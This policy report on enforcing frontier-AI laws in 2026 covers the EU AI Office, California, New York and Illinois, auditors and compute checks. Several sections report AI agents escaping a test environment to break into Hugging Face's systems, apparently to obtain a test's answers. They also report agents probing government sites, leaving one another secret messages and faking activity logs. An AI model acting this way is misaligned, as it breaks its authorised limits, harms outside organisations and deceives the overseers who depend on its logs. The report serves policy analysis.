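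Both studies mostly concern how the government uses AI itself, which is a different job from supervising a developer. Digital Government Hub (2026), summarising research by the Brookings Institution, reports more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies, five times as many uses as in 2023. The improvement between the two Stanford studies is good evidence that White House pressure can get agencies to publish documents on time, but it does little to show that they could find an error in a document that OpenAI had written.

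### Staff at the EU AI Office

The AI Office employed around 125 people in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, but most of them do other work, such as funding research and promoting the use of AI. In July The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

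A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on what the office tries to do. In mid-2025 only 12 developers had models above 10^25 operations, so the unit has about three people for each, which is reasonable for reading documents and asking questions. But if Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, 77 models will have passed the threshold by the end of 2026, about two for every person in the unit. Not all of them fall under EU law, but a serious evaluation of just one model can occupy several specialists for weeks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160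 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups made a similar complaint to the Commission in May 2026.

The EU AI Office has been slow to hire, especially at the top. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant five months later despite "dozens of applications", according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). The office has since filled it. It has had more success at lower levels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names early recruits to the safety unit from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

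Meanwhile, lawmakers have given the office more work. The July 2026 amendments put it in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Since 2 December it has also shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

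### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Act lets the office step up enforcement in stages. It can first request documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require changes or restrict sales. Before it evaluates a model or imposes these measures, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation, as long as the office does not accept vague assurances.

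For the first year of the duties, the office had to rely on informal compliance talks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and describes two sets:

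- Questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- Questions about copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

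The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request concerning the AI systems that the office supervises. But according to Mondaq, requests to model providers are binding, and providers can be fined for ignoring them or giving misleading answers.

A harder case followed in October, when the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test. The office sent questions to both companies on the scientific panel's advice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

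The companies could object that the Act does not cover a model they were still testing. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, have warned that the rules leave out research and testing. If a company challenges the Commission on this, the office will need legal expertise as much as technical expertise.

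The Hugging Face case also exposed a weakness in how the office learns of incidents. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". An agency that depends on developers to report incidents may hear of them no sooner than the public does. The office has since opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. These should give it other sources.

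The office has also had trouble getting access to models. It and its outside evaluators struggled for months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, partly because of US export-control orders. The office now has a legal right to access, but American companies must also obey US law, and an EU official admitted anonymously that the same problem could happen again.

All of the office's known acts under its new powers are requests for information, which is normal for a new regulator. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of the duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but imposed its first fine only in December 2025. If enforcement against AI companies also takes two years, they will have replaced the models in question several times by then.

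### Emergency managers and a financial regulator

California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives developers' reports under SB 53 and must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027. The law gives it no power to test models or inspect companies, so if a developer reports that its model deceived its engineers but that the problem is now under control, the office can pass the report on but can't check this for itself.

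The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can subpoena records and sue. It is easy to prove that a developer published no framework or released a model without a report, but much harder to prove that it ignored its own framework, because the evidence is inside the company. California therefore relies heavily on employees to report violations, since they know far more about a company's practices than an outside inspector could learn in a short visit. But the state will then find out only about problems that an employee has noticed and is willing to report.

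New York's Department of Financial Services looks better suited to the job because it writes detailed rules, examines banks and insurers, and has enforced cybersecurity requirements since 2017. Developers will pay for the department's new AI office, so the office should depend less on the state's annual budget. But examining a bank's passwords and backups does not teach staff how to look for deception in a language model, so the office will have to recruit people with that skill.

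In Illinois, developers file with the emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the state leaves most of the checking to private auditors, starting in 2028.

These problems need not make the rules unenforceable, because only a few developers meet the states' conditions for the heaviest duties. Four or five specialists could read everything those developers file. A state without such specialists would probably notice if a document was missing, but not if it was wrong.

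### Expertise without powers

The federal government's specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it that year. CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a closed model, but not to test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

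The UK built the largest of these teams. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a task force the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It is more than twice the size of the EU's safety unit, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

Voluntary access works well while developers value the institute's advice and want good relations with the government. Even then, a developer can decide which version of a model to share and how long testers have before release. If a company had something to hide, the institute would lose access when it most needed it. EU staff, by contrast, can insist on answers but may lack the time to check them.

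In the table, "not found" means that no public figure or act has come to light as of early December 2026.

| Body | Staff for this work | Money | Powers over developers | Acts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 to about 40 in the safety unit; 71 with the compliance unit | Not found | Demand documents and access, test models, restrict sales, fine | Requests to more than 30 companies; questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
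| California Office of Emergency Services | Not found | Not found | Receive reports and risk summaries | First yearly summary due from 2027 |
| California attorney general | Not found | Not found | Subpoena records, sue | No lawsuit under SB 53 found |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Not found | Charges on developers | Write rules, enforce them | Duties start January 2027 |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Not found | Not found | Receive disclosures and incident reports | Disclosures start January 2027, audits January 2028 |
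| US CAISI | Not found | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None | Tests by agreement; tests of open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 90 technical, of around 250 (August 2025) | £100 million at launch in 2023 | None | Tests by agreement |

### Checking a compute figure that nobody publishes

Coverage under each of these laws depends first on the amount of compute used in training, and the largest developers have mostly stopped publishing that figure. This is a problem when a company claims its model is just below a threshold, but it hardly matters for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leading models are undoubtedly far above the EU's threshold and probably above the states'.

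Suppose that a developer tells New York's regulator that its largest model took 7.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which would keep it outside the RAISE Act. The regulator asks for the details. The developer reports a trillion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.3 × 10^13) = 7.8 × 10^25 operations

Its hardware logs list 36,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation. That comes to about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The two methods agree to within 5%, which suggests the estimate is sound.

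But both sets of figures came from the developer, so the regulator looks for outside evidence. With cooling and networking, a data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip of this kind, so the run should have drawn about 50 megawatts, and the electricity company can confirm that it did. However, that power use is consistent with a wide range of training totals, depending on utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the chips would have performed 5.6 × 10^25 operations, while at 55% they would have performed just over 10^26, and the model would be covered. Power data can therefore expose a large lie about a run's size, but they can't show whether a run near the threshold exceeded it.

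A run that the developer left out would be harder still to catch. If the company did another 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in a second data centre, the true total would be 1.03 × 10^26, but the figures for the first data centre would still match. To find the second run, the regulator would need a list of all the company's computing clusters, its contracts with cloud providers, and somebody inside the company to question. Tax inspectors do this kind of work routinely, and it takes more accounting than AI research. It also requires the legal right to see the records, which the AI Office has. California's attorney general could use a subpoena, but would first need a reason to suspect a company that had filed nothing.

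Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register to address this. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country, and confidentially disclose the compute, parameters, data sources, safety tests and known risks to the government. The models would not have to meet a standard, but developers would face a penalty for false or incomplete entries. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, just as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. Thousands of companies would therefore share the work of enforcement, and suspending a dangerous model's registration would quickly cut it off from its customers.

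Hadfield also wants the register's staff to learn from the entries, so that the government gradually builds the expertise it lacks. The plan would help when companies don't publish their figures, but it would not by itself reveal a false figure. Customers' checks also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### Handing the checking to private auditors

If agencies can't do the checking, they could license private firms to do it. Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides on an outcome and competing licensed firms work out how to test for it. For biological weapons, the required outcome might be that a model adds nothing to what a terrorist could do with existing tools. Each developer would choose a firm and meet its requirements. The government would supervise the firms, which would have to keep showing that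 their methods achieved the outcome.

Hadfield's proposal tries to correct two faults in current rules. Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as they do under SB 53. Nobody has established methods for measuring the risk either, so officials can't write them into a regulation. Under the proposal, elected governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and private firms would be paid to invent the methods.

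*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a voluntary version. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball was a fellow of Fathom, a non-profit that supported a similar California bill.

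State senator Jerry McNerney proposed that bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, it would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Certification by one of them would have strengthened a developer's defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A related bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a register helps to remove auditors who have been caught acting dishonestly, but enrolment does not prove that an auditor is competent.

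In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its auditor and remains responsible to the state for its own compliance. Under Ball's plan and SB 813, the developer also chooses its certifier, but gains some protection in court. If the certifier is careless, a person harmed by the model may then have a weaker claim against the developer and no obvious claim against anyone else. The threat of a lawsuit is one of the few reasons a company has to be more careful than its regulator requires, so a state that weakens that threat needs to be confident in its certifiers. Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing for customers by being lenient.

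### When polluters paid their own auditors

Other industries have tried letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors under the usual system regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

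For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Financial auditing has a similar history. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

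Illinois has chosen the payment arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The risk may be greater in AI because auditors have so few potential clients. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of that business by offending one of them. Illinois could keep private audits and reduce the problem by collecting the fees itself, assigning an auditor to each company, and repeating some of the auditors' work.

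The last of these reforms is the hardest to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second person could measure the same chimney's emissions and check whether they exceeded the limit. No such measurement exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Hadfield's plan works best where failures are frequent enough to count, as with accidents involving self-driving cars. A certifier of catastrophic risk could be negligent for years before anyone found out.

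Some questions in an AI audit have checkable answers, such as whether the company ran the tests its framework promised, who could copy the model's weights, and how much compute the training used. The Illinois audit mostly concerns questions of this kind, and an inspector could repeat a sample of the work and compare the answers. But the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

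### Can public agencies hire fast enough?

Supporters of private auditors reply that the alternative is an understaffed public agency. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that federal hiring is slow and that salaries reach only about $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and fewer than 2% into government. Hadfield argues that hiring alone would not solve the problem, because most knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. An expert who leaves OpenAI for a public agency loses access to the company's models, data and computers.

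The British institute is the best counterexample to the claim about hiring. It recruited about 90 technical staff in little more than two years, even though British government salaries are also far below those of AI companies. The EU has attracted good people too, but it took much longer to fill its senior posts. Governments can evidently build a small technical team if they allow higher pay and faster recruitment for it.

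The cost of staffing is modest by the industry's standards. Pour Demain recommends 160 people, who would cost €24 million a year if each cost €150,000. Clark estimated that one training run of 10^26 operations in 2024 would cost $104 million. Christoph calculates that a single fine at the legal maximum could exceed €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size.

Private auditors would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and could outbid the agencies for them. A government that relied entirely on private auditors would have nobody who could tell a good auditor from a bad one. California, New York and Illinois would therefore still have to hire some specialists of their own to license the firms and repeat a sample of their work.

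## Have the rules held back any model so far?

As of early December 2026, no compute threshold is publicly known to have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. The US government forced Anthropic's two most advanced models out of use for nearly three weeks in June 2026, but it acted under export law, and its order did not depend on training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work after AI agents escaped their control. The laws with thresholds have mainly affected what developers publish. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California officials decided the state's reporting duty did not apply.

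A rule constrains a model if, without the rule, the developer would have trained, released or used the model differently. A safety framework or a pause does not count if the company would have adopted it anyway. Outsiders have to judge by timing, legal documents and the reasons that companies and officials give, so they will miss some effects. For example, a developer might never mention that it spent an extra two weeks testing a model because of the EU's AI Act.

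### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that limited its use for some cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic had tightly restricted access to Mythos because of fears about cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

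On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that by 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

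The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* cites two legal bases: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", and part of a regulation that restricts exports to foreign military-intelligence users. The order applied to Anthropic's own staff because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. National Law Review calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

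This case passes the test because, without the order, customers would have kept using both models. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models, although shutting out its foreign employees may have slowed research that relied on the two models.

The government was reportedly concerned that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Training compute was not a factor, and the department could have sent the same letter about a model trained with far less of it. An earlier export rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, did use a compute threshold. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

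It is much less clear that the suspension made anyone safer. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that, according to Anthropic, the only method officials had described to it was asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could do the same and that security staff used them for this every day. Anthropic had also tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases.

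The department did not publish an explanation. According to Zafar, the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and when they ended, Anthropic still did not know why they had been imposed. The case is good evidence that the US government can stop the use of a model within hours under existing law, but it gives little reason to think officials can tell which models they should stop.

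Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would come closer to this standard because it requires a finding and a hearing.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI held back its models several times after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

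OpenAI also judged that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). These pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, Agence France-Presse reported.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several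 weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The companies made these decisions because of their own incidents and test results. A compute threshold is an unlikely explanation for the timing, because the leading models of 2026 had probably passed 10^26 operations well before the pauses, and no law required a developer to stop when a model reached that level.

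California's law may still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during the development of a model with "critical" capabilities, so continuing without them could have violated SB 53, which covers OpenAI partly because of the 10^26 threshold. But OpenAI had a framework before SB 53, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying its main product. Bad publicity, pressure from staff and the prospect of lawsuits probably mattered more.

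### Models withheld from Europe

Meta is the best-known example of a developer withholding models from the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about privacy law and whether Meta could train models on Europeans' posts and photographs. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, also gives no rights to EU residents or companies based there, although they can use other companies' products that contain the model.

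Compute does not explain Meta's choice. The two Llama 4 models it released each have 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives roughly 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations, so both appear to be below the EU's threshold. Meta had placed no such restriction on Llama 3.1 405B, a text model that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

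There seems to be no public case of a developer keeping a model out of the EU because it had crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Europeans did lose access to Fable 5 in 2026, but because of a US government order. The AI Office's known enforcement so far consists of requests for information. Companies may have quietly delayed releases to finish the Act's paperwork.

### Frameworks under SB 53, and a complaint

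SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its weaker effects should be easier to find. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published safety frameworks before the law required them, and long reports on new models were already common. The main change for these companies is that they can now be fined for breaking a published promise.

The first public complaint came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The company's framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

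An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. No penalty or ruling on the complaint is publicly known.

The dispute shows one difficulty in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. OpenAI drafted the sentence in question and could defend itself by offering its own interpretation. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general sued. If he won, SB 53 would allow a fine but would not let him have the model withdrawn.

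Companies can also change their frameworks. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, recently warned that many of them were quietly walking back their safety commitments. SB 53 can make such changes public, but it doesn't prevent them.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the confidential risk summaries that developers send the state have changed anything. They may not learn much from the state's yearly incident report either, because the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

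Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

### Who had to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its own test had caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

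The breach was the first serious test of incident reporting, and the laws with compute thresholds gave no clear duty to report it:

| Law | Did it require a report? | To whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state; outside experts are less certain | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force, but uses the same definition as California | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
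| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force, but uses the same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Unclear, because OpenAI was still testing one of the models | AI Office, without undue delay; the voluntary code gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

If SB 53 had required a report on the breach, OpenAI would have had to file it by 5 August at the latest, counting from its public statement. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI was subject to the law because of its training compute, but Snow was referring to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which does not depend on compute.

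Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind the breach did not cause. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably fell outside such a test, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the deception, since nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

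The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given the state's view two weeks earlier. In September, the Office of Emergency Services still told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

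On catastrophic risk, OpenAI's own description makes the breach look closer to a reportable incident. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Whether this amounts to a *material* increase in the risk of mass casualties is a matter of judgement, which SB 53 leaves first to the developer.

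Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He has a reasonable case, because the bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if no one was injured. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could also have disputed whether that bill applied.

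A report under SB 53 would have told the state little in any case because, according to Arnold and Llerena, the current laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. METR and Redwood provided much more detail, but only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI limited what they could examine. Their review covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures.

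Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents, in which agents from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that, when the law passed, nothing at the frontier companies would have required an incident report.

### California turns to older laws

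California eventually demanded answers without relying on the incident-reporting duty. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A group of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

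On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

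OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's two claims are based on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles what SB 53 forbids, but the older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The fine is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but if the state wins, a judge could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful practices. Such an order would constrain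 OpenAI's models, and the state could seek it whether or not a model had crossed 10^26, because neither law uses a compute threshold.

Public Citizen and other non-profits went further a few days earlier. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and asked for a halt to further development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. No legislature had adopted such a restriction.

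### Is disclosure useless, or a first step?

The events of 2026 support criticism of disclosure laws. OpenAI had published a safety framework, but its agents still attacked another company. The breach involved an unreleased model, for which SB 53 requires no transparency report. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has had no visible effect on the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047's audits and wider duties could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor might have questioned the test environment, but a yearly audit could also have missed the flaw the agents exploited.

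By contrast, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is meant to give them the evidence to choose better rules later. On this view, it is too soon to judge SB 53 by whether it has stopped a model, although the report says California still needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

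Information about the breach did lead to new rules and proposals. CBS News reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would address the gap in the law that left the Hugging Face breach uncovered.

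But most of this information came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary statements, the investigators OpenAI invited and the attorney general's inquiry, with little coming from SB 53. The sequence is good evidence that learning of a failure leads people to propose stricter rules, but it only weakly supports the idea that current disclosure laws reveal such failures.

Voluntary disclosure also discourages openness, because the most open companies attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents is now in a lawsuit against it, while a competitor that kept no count would have had nothing to hand over. Arnold and Llerena propose reducing this problem by requiring every developer to report unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those in unreleased models. Under their proposal, companies could anonymise and combine some reports, and agencies could revise the list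 of reportable events and investigate serious ones.

The legislators behind the three state laws did not want to wait for such amendments. In September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a common limit on how fast they develop AI, with independent checks, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact should not replace legislation, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

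## How do the campaigners relate to the AI companies?

The best-funded campaign for AI safety rules has taken $40 million from Anthropic and millions more from people who work there. Most campaigners, however, are not allied with the industry. Both the groups that negotiate over bills and those that want to stop frontier development attacked the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026. OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its critics, and its president helped fund a campaign against the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act.

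### Who the campaigners are

Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project use ordinary lobbying. They help legislators write bills, negotiate over the wording and often accept less than they wanted. Encode sponsored SB 1047 and later joined the Secure AI Project and others in sponsoring SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does similar work in Congress.

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop companies from building the most powerful systems. PauseAI organises protests, ControlAI lobbies legislators, and MIRI wrote the most detailed draft treaty for a compute cap. They have less to negotiate about with the companies, because no frontier company could accept their main demand and carry on as before.

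Consumer groups and unions have other grievances about AI, such as jobs, privacy and the safety of children. Demand Progress, which organised the letter against the Great American AI Act, also runs a website that tracks the industry's election spending. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the group's AI adviser introduced the site by talking about chatbots accused of flirting with children and helping to plan a mass shooting. These groups join the safety campaigners when a bill threatens state laws, but they have little reason to trust one AI company more than another.

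The safety groups and the companies grew out of the same small community and share some donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded MIRI, helped to found the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which distributes much of his money, has given millions of dollars to MIRI and the Center for AI Safety. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy co-founded.

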